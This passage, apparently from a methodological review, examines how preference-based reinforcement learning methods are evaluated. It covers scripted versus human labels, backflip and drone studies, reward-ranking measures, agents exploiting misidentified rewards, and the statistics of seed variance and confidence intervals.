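These studies show that the methods can work with some people. In one study, twelve participants, most of them probably familiar with machine learning, trained a cart-pole agent with 48 comparisons each. A few participants are also enough to reveal that a method fails when people provide the labels, which would be valuable to know.

The human studies are much less useful than the synthetic benchmarks for choosing a method. With scripted labels, Muslimani and Taylor tested SDP in 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and VOTP was compared with eight other methods. With human labels, SDP, R4 and RRM were each compared with one other method. VOTP was compared with none in simulation, but it beat two on a real robot arm, where one person supplied five or ten labels per task. It lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts and opened a drawer in 7 of 10,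 while the same learning algorithm without the copied labels succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts at each task. With only ten attempts each, differences of this size could be due to chance.

Suppose three methods score 80, 70 and 60 with scripted labels, and 75, 60 and 78 with human labels. A user study that compares only the first two would confirm that the first is better than the second, but would not show that the third is now the best. Kim and colleagues' locomotion results, where the best reward model depended on the teacher, show that such reversals can happen. The margins between methods are often small enough to allow them. On the Meta-World tasks, VOTP led the next-best method by 3.6 points with scripted labels, and its overall average shifted by 3.1 points when the label source changed.

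Muslimani and Taylor chose PEBBLE as the baseline because it had performed about as well as the other algorithms with scripted labels. This assumes that the algorithms would also perform alike with human labels, which is part of what a user study should test. R4's human study has a similar gap. R4 matched or beat three algorithms that learn from comparisons when the feedback was simulated, but the human study included none of them, so it can't show whether people teach better by rating or by comparing.

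Sometimes the human study measures a different outcome from the simulation. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents an interface for comparing groups of clips at once. In simulation, it raised the trained agents' returns by 69%. In the expert study, the main result was that people produced 87% more preferences than with ordinary comparisons. More preferences should help, but only if they are about as accurate as those from ordinary comparisons.

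Some of these researchers could have tested more competing methods with little extra effort. SDP and RRM need new labels for every run, but R4's participants rated fixed recordings, and VOTP's human labels also cover fixed datasets. The VOTP researchers could have trained all eight competing methods on the same labels without collecting more, and they already had the code for all eight.

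## Backflips and drone aerobatics: behaviour with no adequate reward to score against

The Hopper's standard task reward depends mainly on forward progress, so it is no use for labelling or scoring a backflip. Preference learning is meant for tasks like this, but few experiments use them. An experimenter who does use one needs another way to decide whether the agent succeeded.

### Two backflips, judged on video

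In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained the Hopper to do backflips with 900 queries, which they answered themselves in less than an hour. They used another 800 queries to train the Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg. Their procedure for judging such tasks was to state the goal in plain language, ask a person how well the agent met it, and publish videos. They report that the Hopper consistently flips, lands upright and repeats, but they give no count of attempts or falls.

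The video is still good evidence that the method can produce a backflip, since anyone can recognise one and random flailing would not produce a series of them with upright landings. It is much weaker evidence about which of two methods works better.

In 2023, Kim and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model by training the Hopper to do a double backflip in each jump. The agent trained with Preference Transformer, whose rewards can depend on earlier time steps, learned the movement from 300 queries, in three rounds of 100. An agent trained with a per-step reward model failed to learn it. The published evidence is six frames and some videos, including one of a triple backflip.

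Kim and colleagues argue that the per-step model failed because the reward has to reflect how many times the robot has already turned. A hopper that is upside down on its first rotation can look much like one on its second, so a per-step model has little information to tell them apart. However, a per-step reward for height and fast spinning might also produce double flips, and the paper doesn't say how many runs failed. Better tuning greatly improved a per-step model's score on one of the Hopper recordings, so the failure here may also have come from the implementation.

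The drop from 900 queries in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 study to 300 in Kim and colleagues' does not show that the newer method is three times as efficient, because the studies also used different clip lengths and reinforcement learning algorithms. Kim and colleagues' clips lasted 3 seconds and the 2017 clips 1.5, so the raters had 30 minutes of footage to watch in the newer study and 45 in the older one. Christiano and colleagues had found that the reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame.

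### One annotator teaches a drone to loop

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, taught a small drone two manoeuvres. In a powerloop, the drone flies round a vertical circle again and again. The vertical figure-8 joins two such loops. For the powerloop they also wrote a reward function, which they used for synthetic labels and as a baseline:

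$$r = 0.5\,v - 3\,d - \text{(penalty for jerky commands)}.$$

Here $v$ is the drone's speed along the circle, capped at a maximum, and $d$ is its distance from the vertical plane containing the circle.

Their method, REC (Reward Ensemble under Confidence), modifies PrefPPO, the older of the two algorithms in B-Pref. Each reward network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every time step instead of a single number. Over a segment, the means add up to $\mu$ and the squared standard deviations add up to $\sigma^2$. The predicted probability that a person prefers segment 1 is then

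$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

Suppose the means are 3 and 2. The Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of 0.73 for these sums, whatever the standard deviations. REC gives 0.76 if both standard deviations are 1, but only 0.59 if both are 3, so a network can represent uncertainty about a pair without moving the two sums closer together. Doubling all the means and standard deviations would leave the probability unchanged. An extra loss term prevents this drift by holding the average standard deviation near a target.

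REC trains five of these networks on the drone task. The agent receives their average prediction plus a random bonus, which tends to be larger where the networks disagree, to encourage exploration. Before each round of retraining, REC restarts the network that predicted the newest labels worst.

In simulation, Merk and colleagues trained three agents per method, using 1,000 synthetic labels for each agent that learned from preferences. These are the best average scores on the hand-written reward:

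| Training method | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward, no labels | 432.4 | 190.8 |
| PrefPPO | 238.9 | 157.5 |
| PrefPPO with the probabilistic loss | 281.0 | 187.4 |
| The same, with the exploration bonus | 153.9 | 174.2 |
| REC (the same, with restarts) | 382.4 | 80.8 |

REC reached 88.4% of the score from direct training, and PrefPPO reached 55.2%. But agents often got stuck after the first half-flip. Merk and colleagues also say they could not show statistical significance in all conditions. The probabilistic loss on its own added only 42 points, far less than the spread between runs, so it is unclear whether it helped.

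One annotator then supplied 1,000 human labels for the powerloop. This took 1,064 comparisons, because the program replaced every pair the annotator marked "can't tell". The session, including training, lasted 4 hours and 43 minutes. The annotator also chose which saved version of the policy to keep, whereas for the agents trained on synthetic labels that choice was made using the hand-written reward.

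The policies then flew a real 220-gram drone without further training. As with the backflips, the evidence is pictures of the flights. With the same settings, a policy learned the figure-8 from another 1,000 human labels. The figure-8 better demonstrates the purpose of preference learning, since nobody had written a reward for it, but it was not scored or compared with another method.

### What 60.7% agreement means for synthetic labels

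Merk and colleagues also checked how often the annotator's choices on the powerloop matched the hand-written reward. Leaving out ties, they agreed on 60.7% of pairs. (One passage calls this agreement with "the reward model", but the abstract and the discussion make clear that it means the hand-written reward.)

Random guessing would give 50% agreement. A labeller who copied the annotator on 21.4% of pairs and tossed a coin for the rest would be expected to reach 60.7%, the same as the reward. With roughly 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the reward did better than chance, though not by much. Synthetic labels made from it would contradict this annotator on 39.3% of the untied pairs, about four times the error rate of B-Pref's Mistake teacher.

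More synthetic labels might not help, because the errors of a reward that scores the wrong thing don't average out as Mistake's do. REC's 88.4% therefore measures how well it recovers a formula that only loosely matches the annotator's choices.

The figure probably makes the reward look worse than it is, though. Half the pairs in the paper's table of settings (a third, according to the main text) were chosen because the reward networks disagreed on them, and many of these were probably close calls. If the reward matched the annotator on only 50% of them, it must have matched on about 71% of the randomly chosen half. The clips also lasted only 1.25 seconds.

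The camera is another likely cause. Half a metre of drift out of the circle's plane lowers the score by 1.5 points per step, as much as flying round the circle at 3 metres per second adds. A camera that faces the loop head-on would hardly show this drift. Merk and colleagues warn that judgements of a manoeuvre depend on the viewing angle. In such cases the formula is based on better information than the annotator has, and the annotator might have given the same label as the formula with a second camera.

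Merk and colleagues take the low agreement as a sign of how hard it is to write a reward that captures human intent. They may be right, but agents trained on synthetic labels from this reward also learned to fly powerloops. The disagreement matters only if people would prefer the flights learned from human labels, and label agreement doesn't measure that preference.

### Asking people to compare the finished agents

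Kharyal and colleagues note in a footnote that the evaluation of reward functions is not well defined in the literature. The most direct way to compare finished agents is to show people the behaviour of two agents without revealing which is which. Kim and colleagues ran blind trials of this kind on AntMaze, judging 40 trials themselves for each pair of reward models, and Preference Transformer won.

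If 40 trials are independent and none end in a tie, one side must win at least 27 to reach significance at the usual 5% level. These trials came from eight training runs per model with five episodes each, and episodes from the same run show similar behaviour, so the effective sample is smaller than 40.

The judges had also labelled the training data and were evaluating their own method. Hiding the agents' identities prevents deliberate favouritism, but a judge who has watched hundreds of clips may still recognise a familiar gait. Even with perfect blinding, the test would show only that the agents please the people whose labels trained them. That is enough if the aim is to satisfy one user, but other people might judge the agents differently.

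Kim and colleagues also skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally. This avoids meaningless choices, but it hides how often the agents fail. If both agents failed in 90 of 100 pairs and the first won 8 of the other 10, it would be preferred 80% of the time despite failing in at least 90% of pairs. Reporting the skipped pairs would solve this.

AntMaze needed the blind test least, because its task reward already measured success and the transformer scored highest on that too. The double backflip had no such score, so outside judges should have compared the videos in a few dozen blind trials.

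### Comparing two rankings of the same behaviour

Judging a reward model by the agents it produces requires training them first. It takes less compute to set aside some of the labelled pairs, fit the reward model to the rest, and count how often it predicts the held-out labels. Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the labels for each of their networks and used them to control overfitting.

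Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a related measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares how a person and a reward function rank the same trajectories:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order under the reward function and in the person's ranking, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

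Suppose a reward function for the Hopper simply counts turns in the air:

| Trajectory | Person's rank | Turns in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Double flip, upright landing | 1 | 2 |
| Single flip, upright landing | 2 | 1 |
| Hop without a flip | 3 | 0 |
| Flip that ends in a crash | 4 | 1.5 |

Four trajectories make six pairs. The reward function wrongly ranks the crash above the single flip and the hop, so $P = 4$, $Q = 2$ and the coefficient is 2/6, or 0.33. If the crash came after exactly one turn, it would tie with the single flip, giving $P = 4$, $Q = 1$ and $X_0 = 1$, and the coefficient would rise to $3/\sqrt{6 \times 5} = 0.55$. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the share of matching pairs minus 1, so the drone study's 60.7% corresponds to 0.21.

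The coefficient needs no true reward function, and it treats some well-shaped rewards fairly. Potential-based shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step, where $\Phi$ is the potential of a state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Over $T$ steps, the discounted additions sum to

$$\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

In an infinite trajectory the first term vanishes, and the second is the same for all trajectories that start in the same state, so the ranking doesn't change. The clips used in preference learning are short and usually start in different states, so this guarantee doesn't hold for them, and a harmless shaping term can change the score.

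The coefficient also counts all pairs equally, however serious the mistake. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward function for driving ranks a policy with a 10% chance of crashing above staying parked. A person would reverse that pair but agree with the other five, so the coefficient is 0.67. This is double the score in the Hopper example, although most people would consider the driving error worse.

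The result also depends on which trajectories people rank. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set, for instance one drawn from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small grid world, scores based on 12 trajectories closely tracked scores based on 1,200. A walking robot can go wrong in many more ways, so 12 trajectories may be too few.

Some evidence suggests that the coefficient helps people pick better rewards. In the grid world, 11 practitioners chose the reward function that trained better agents in 65% of cases without the coefficient and 93% with it. But the "expert" ranking in that study came from the task's performance measure, so this was another test with synthetic preferences.

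*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used human labels instead. One author judged 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft, and 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of its reward function. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for the six people who saw the coefficient and 20% for the five who did not. With so few participants, the standard errors are large, at 18 and 20 percentage points. The paper also turns the coefficient into a training loss. A reward model trained with that loss would need fresh labels for its evaluation, because otherwise it would be graded on its own training target.

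### Accurate reward models that agents exploited

A more serious weakness of held-out agreement and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is that both test a reward model only on recorded behaviour. A model can rank that behaviour almost perfectly and still produce a bad agent, because training pushes the agent towards whatever the model gives high reward, including behaviour that was never recorded.

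*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* demonstrates this on Reacher and two robot-arm tasks, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. The trajectories came from expert agents that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. Training used all 52,326 pairs among 324 trajectories, labelled according to the task reward, and the test used pairs from 60 other trajectories. Success rates are averages of three runs.

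| Task | Held-out agreement | Success with learned reward | Success with task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

If none of the test pairs tied, the corresponding coefficients would be 0.93, 0.95 and 0.86.

In the feeding task, the recorded spoons nearly always approached the mouth from the front. Suppose their positions were 30, 20, 10 and 0 centimetres in front of it. A reward equal to minus the spoon's position ranks all four correctly. But a spoon 20 centimetres behind the mouth is at −20, so it gets a reward of +20, which is higher than the 0 for actual feeding. The trained agent did move the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head.

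On Reacher, fast joint movement happened to correlate with slightly higher reward in the recordings, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin. Under the learned reward, this agent scored 45.0 and the agent trained on the task reward scored only 3.4. Under the task reward, they scored −42.7 and −5.6 respectively. Training had therefore maximised the wrong reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of mistake "reward confusion".

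More labels barely helped on Reacher, where the success rate was 4% with 780 pairs, 5% with 7,140 and 10% with 52,326. With B-Pref's Stoc and Skip teachers, the reward models matched or exceeded the oracle's held-out accuracy, but the agents trained on them performed far worse.

On Half-Cheetah, however, with 7,140 pairs or more, the learned reward no longer scored the poor agent trained on it meaningfully higher than the expert. The paper attributes this to the simple task reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. High held-out agreement may therefore be a better guide on the standard running tasks than on the more complicated ones for which people want preference learning.

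These experiments also fixed all the labels before training, whereas the raters in the backflip and drone experiments could have marked down a trick like spinning once it appeared. An alternative is to penalise the agent for departing from the recorded behaviour, but *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* reports worse performance with this penalty.

Both ranking measures would detect the fault if the test set included the trained agent's own behaviour. Suppose a reward model ranks three recorded Reacher trajectories correctly, for a coefficient of 1. If the spinning arm is added, and a person ranks it last while the reward model ranks it first, all three new pairs are wrong and the coefficient falls to (3 − 3)/6 = 0. But getting that fourth trajectory requires training the agent, which removes much of the saving over judging finished agents. Training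 on each corrected reward model also produces a new agent that needs its own check.

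## How much results vary between training runs

Two agents trained by the same method on the same labels can get very different scores. Kim and colleagues trained their per-step reward model eight times on one set of human labels for Hopper's medium-replay recording. The agents' scores averaged 11.56, with a standard deviation of 30.27. Hopper scores can hardly fall below 0, so almost certainly seven runs scored near 1 and one scored near 86. The labels evidently contained enough information for an agent to learn to hop, but whether a given run learned it was mostly luck.

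### Where the randomness comes in

Chance affects a PbRL experiment at five points.

1. A program picks the pairs of segments to query.
2. Someone labels them. Another rater might read the instructions differently, and the same rater might answer differently the next day.
3. The reward model starts from random weights and sees the labels in a random order.
4. The agent also starts from random weights. In the online loop it explores partly at random, and in the offline setting it learns from random batches of the recording.
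5. The final test covers a limited number of episodes.

Luck during testing can also matter. Kim and colleagues tested each robot-arm agent on 50 episodes. If an agent's true success rate is 70%, its measured rate in a test of that size has a standard deviation of 6.5 points from luck alone. The success rates of their eight transformer agents trained to move cans from the skilled operator's recording had a standard deviation of 5.89 points, so the agents may all have been equally good.

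In online training with a scripted teacher, a new seed usually changes everything, including the clips, pairs and labels, because early exploration differs. In offline training with human labels, a new seed changes only the training and the test, because the pairs and answers are fixed. A hundred such offline runs would measure very precisely how well one set of labels works, but would not show what a new group of raters would have produced.

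In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) drew attention to this problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained ten Half-Cheetah agents with identical settings but different seeds, then split them into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that they looked as if they came from two different algorithms.

### What each study repeated

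| Study | Runs per condition | What changed between runs | Error figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | 5 with synthetic labels, 1 with human labels | Not stated | None described |
| Lee and colleagues | 10 | Not stated in the main text | 95% interval around an interquartile mean |
| Kim and colleagues | 8 | Reward model and agent; labels fixed | Standard deviation |
| Yuan and colleagues | 3 | Not stated; crowd labels fixed | Standard deviation |
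| Metcalf and colleagues | 10 | Seed, and which of the crowd's labels each run used | Standard error on the curves; undefined in the main table |
| Kharyal and colleagues, human ratings | 5 for each of 6 or 7 people | Person, reward model and agent | Standard deviation, apparently between people |

Only Kharyal and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate sets of human labels. Metcalf and colleagues instead gave each run a different sample of one crowd's labels. Because any two samples share on average 50 to 58 of their 100 pairs per round, the spread between runs understates how much results would change with a new crowd and new clips. Christiano and colleagues suspected that contractors who labelled the same Atari run were inconsistent with one another, but they couldn't measure this with only one human run per task.

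The bracketed figures in Metcalf and colleagues' main table can't be spreads between runs. For standing with synthetic labels, the figure is 0.19 for the first 190,000 steps, 0.03 for the rest and 0.21 for the whole of training. A run's overall score is 38% of its early score plus 62% of its late score, so if these were standard deviations between runs, the overall figure could be at most 0.38 × 0.19 + 0.62 × 0.03 = 0.09, which is below the reported 0.21. All six rows of the table are consistent with the brackets giving the spread over points in training, which would mostly reflect the agents' improvement.

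This affects how much we can trust the oracle's late leads of 0.35, 0.11 and 0.07. If Metcalf and colleagues pooled the points from all ten runs, the late figures of 0.03 to 0.05 also limit the spread between runs, and the leads are reliable. If they averaged the runs first, the table doesn't show how much the runs vary, and only the standard errors on the learning curves do.

### Two intervals worked out

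The standard deviation (SD) describes how far single runs typically fall from their average. The standard error describes how far the average itself would typically fall from the average of an unlimited number of runs. For $n$ runs,

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\text{SD}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With eight runs, the standard error is about a third of the SD, so an error bar means little unless the paper says which of the two it shows. To compare two methods, we need the standard error of the difference between their averages:

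$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{SD}_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{\text{SD}_2^2}{n_2}}.$$

A 95% interval extends a few standard errors either side of the difference. The number of standard errors comes from the t-distribution and is larger when there are fewer runs. If the interval includes 0, chance could explain the whole difference.

Here are two of Kim and colleagues' comparisons between the transformer and the per-step model, both with human labels and eight runs per model.

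| | Hopper, medium-expert | Hopper, medium-replay |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 68.96 (SD 33.86) | 84.54 (SD 4.07) |
| Per-step model | 57.75 (SD 23.70) | 11.56 (SD 30.27) |
| Difference | 11.2 | 73.0 |
| Standard error of the difference | 14.6 | 10.8 |
| Multiplier | 2.17 | 2.35 |
| 95% interval | −20 to 43 | 48 to 98 |

The medium-expert result doesn't show which model is better, because it is compatible with both a large advantage for the transformer and a moderate one for the per-step model. On the medium-replay recording, the transformer is clearly better, at least with this code and these labels.

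### Three runs are much weaker than eight

Having fewer runs widens the confidence interval because both the standard error and the multiplier increase. If two methods each have an SD of 15 points, which is typical for Hopper, the difference between their averages must exceed the following margin for the 95% interval to exclude 0.

| Runs per method | Margin |
|---|---|
| 3 | 34 points |
| 5 | 22 points |
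| 8 | 16 points |
| 10 | 14 points |

On Hopper's medium-replay recording, Yuan and colleagues report 87.1 (SD 6.1) for crowd labels and 70.1 (SD 14.3) for scripted ones, using IQL and the per-step model. The interval for this 17-point difference is about −13 to 47, too wide to conclude that crowd labels did better. Eight runs with the same averages and spreads would have narrowed it to about 5 to 29, which would support that conclusion.

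One failed run can also sharply lower an average of three. With TD3BC and the per-step model on Walker's medium-expert recording, crowd labels scored an average of 74.5, with an SD of 59.1, while scripted labels averaged 110.4. The only plausible scores that fit the crowd-label average and SD are two near 109 and one near 6, so two of the three agents did about as well as those trained on scripted labels. The interval for the difference between the averages runs from −111 to 183, which is wider than the range of possible scores.

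A small SD from three runs doesn't show that results are stable either, because three runs may land close together by chance. The true SD could plausibly be anywhere between half and six times the reported SD.

In Yuan and colleagues' main table, stars mark the best score for each algorithm and any score whose SD range overlaps with the best score's range. At an SD of 15, two ranges stop overlapping when the averages are 30 points apart, which is less than the 34 points needed with three runs, so a missing star doesn't prove a real difference. The stars also don't follow the rule consistently. On Walker's medium recording with IQL, 79.36 (SD 2.31) has no star, although its range overlaps with that of the best score, 80.91 (SD 3.17).

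### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

The intervals above assume that scores follow a bell curve, but the per-step model's scores do not, because seven runs failed and one succeeded. The formula gives an interval of −14 to 37 for the model's average of 11.56, although a score of −14 is practically impossible.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended two tools for benchmarks with few runs. They also released *rliable*, the software Lee and colleagues used to compute B-Pref's scores.

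With eight runs, the interquartile mean is the average of the middle four scores. If seven runs score 1 and one scores 86, the mean is 11.6 but the interquartile mean is 1, which better describes a typical run.

A bootstrap interval doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve. A program draws eight scores at random from the eight observed ones, allowing repeats, and computes their average. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. In this example, about a third of the sets of eight leave out the one successful run, and the interval goes from 1 to about 33.

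Both tools have drawbacks. If seven runs score 85 and one scores 1, the interquartile mean is 85, which hides the failure. Someone who can train only one robot would want to know that one run in eight failed. The bootstrap can only reuse the observed scores. Three runs allow just ten different combinations, so the interval tends to be too narrow, and it can't reflect a kind of failure that didn't occur in those runs.

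### Did the ranking really change with the teacher?

If we treat all runs as independent and combine the four recordings, we can use the spreads Kim and colleagues report to check roughly whether the best reward model for locomotion really depended on the label source.

| Comparison on locomotion | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer minus recurrent model, human labels | 12.7 | 1 to 25 |
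| Transformer minus recurrent model, scripted labels | −5.5 | −15 to 4 |
| Change when scripted labels replace human ones | −18.2 | −33 to −4 |

The recurrent model's win with scripted labels could easily be due to chance. The 18-point shift between scripted and expert labels probably isn't, so the choice of teacher did affect the comparison, even if the models' order didn't truly reverse. This result is based on only one set of expert labels, and another expert's labels might produce a larger shift or none.

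The same check supports the largest effect in Yuan and colleagues' locomotion results, a 22.9-point drop with crowd labels under TD3BC and the per-step model. The interval for that drop is roughly 10 to 36 points. The interval for the 8.4-point gain with the transformer is about 2 to 15 points.

Yet the second of these results looks doubtful. The transformer's three runs on crowd labels suggest a true average between about 66 and 78, but Pang and colleagues got 51.77 when they reran it. Differences in code or settings evidently changed the score more than the seeds did. An interval over seeds covers only the variation expected when the same laboratory reruns the same program, so other laboratories may get results well outside it.

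### Fifty episodes are not fifty runs

Kharyal and colleagues (2026) follow several good practices. They plot every run, use a statistical test that allows for unequal variances, and lower the significance threshold to 0.0125 because they compare R4 with four other methods on each task.

In their online experiments with simulated ratings, however, the p-values for final return don't fit five runs per method. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good.) On Walker-walk, R4 scored 737 (SD 173) and QPA, a rival method that learns from comparisons, scored 627 (SD 199). The reported p-value is 0.005, which is what 50 independent scores per method would give, whereas five would give about 0.4.

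Several other p-values in these tables are also consistent with 50 scores, so the test probably used ten returns from each run. Ten episodes from one agent mostly measure how good that agent is, so they can't substitute for results from ten separately trained agents.

The paper also tests the area under the learning curve, and these p-values do match a test that uses one number per run. For R4 and QPA on Walker-walk, the p-value is 0.649. The paper reports that R4 learned significantly faster than all four competing methods on three of six tasks. The printed areas and the paper's own significance threshold support this on only one task, in which a humanoid has to stand. R4 may well be the better method, as its average area was higher in nearly every comparison, but five runs are too few to show this for individual tasks.

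### A design that separates raters from seeds

To find out whether a result would hold for new raters, an experimenter needs several sets of human labels and several training runs on each. Suppose $R$ raters each label their own set, and $S$ agents learn from each set. Let $\sigma_R$ be the SD between raters, meaning how much the long-run score depends on who labelled, and $\sigma_S$ the SD between runs on the same labels. The standard error of the overall average is then

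$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{R S}}.$$

More seeds shrink only the second term. If $\sigma_R = 10$ and $\sigma_S = 15$, an experimenter who can afford 40 runs has these options:

| Raters | Runs per rater | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 1 | 2.9 |

An experimenter with only one rater could not calculate the figure of 10.3. The usual calculation over 40 seeds would give 15/√40 = 2.4, because the data include no runs with another rater's labels. Forty raters with one run each give the most precise average, but variation between raters can't then be separated from variation between seeds. Separating them requires two or more runs per rater. With $S$ runs per rater, the variance of the raters' averages estimates $\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2/S$, and the variance within each rater's runs estimates $\sigma_S^2$.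 Subtracting the estimate of $\sigma_S^2/S$ from the variance of the averages gives an estimate of $\sigma_R^2$.

To compare two methods, the experimenter should train both on each rater's labels. The experimenter then averages over seeds, takes the difference between the methods for each rater, and computes the interval from those differences. Suppose six raters give differences of 12, 9, −3, 15, 4 and 11 points. Their average is 8.0 and their SD is 6.5, so the standard error is 6.5/√6 = 2.7. With six raters the multiplier is 2.57, and the interval is about 1 to 15. The number of seeds doesn't appear in this calculation, although more seeds make each rater's difference less noisy.

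Kharyal and colleagues' human study comes closest to this design, with ratings instead of comparisons and one average plotted for each person. On Hopper, R4 led RbRL by 686 points. The printed test value of 3.52 implies a standard error of 195, which gives an interval of about 240 to 1,130. The interval is wide, but unlike the other human-label results here, it includes the variation between people. It might have been narrower if the test had used the difference between the two methods for each person, since both methods learned from the same ratings.

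The full design is feasible for recorded behaviour. Eight raters who each compare 500 pairs at four seconds a pair would need about four and a half hours in total. Kim and colleagues report that training one agent takes about an hour on a single graphics card. Training agents with three reward models and five seeds for each of the eight raters would therefore take 120 hours, or five days, on one card.

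The online loop is harder to repeat because every run needs fresh labels. Forty runs with 700 labels each would take 31 hours of labelling. Each rater would also complete five sessions and might answer differently by the last one, so the order of the methods should vary from rater to rater.

Metcalf and colleagues could run a version of this test without collecting new labels, because they already have about 50 answers for every pair. They could randomly divide their 2,033 participants into five panels, take a majority vote of the roughly ten answers per pair in each panel, and train several agents on each panel's labels. The spread between panels would show how much the result depends on who gave the labels, though all five panels would still be judging the same clips under the same instructions.
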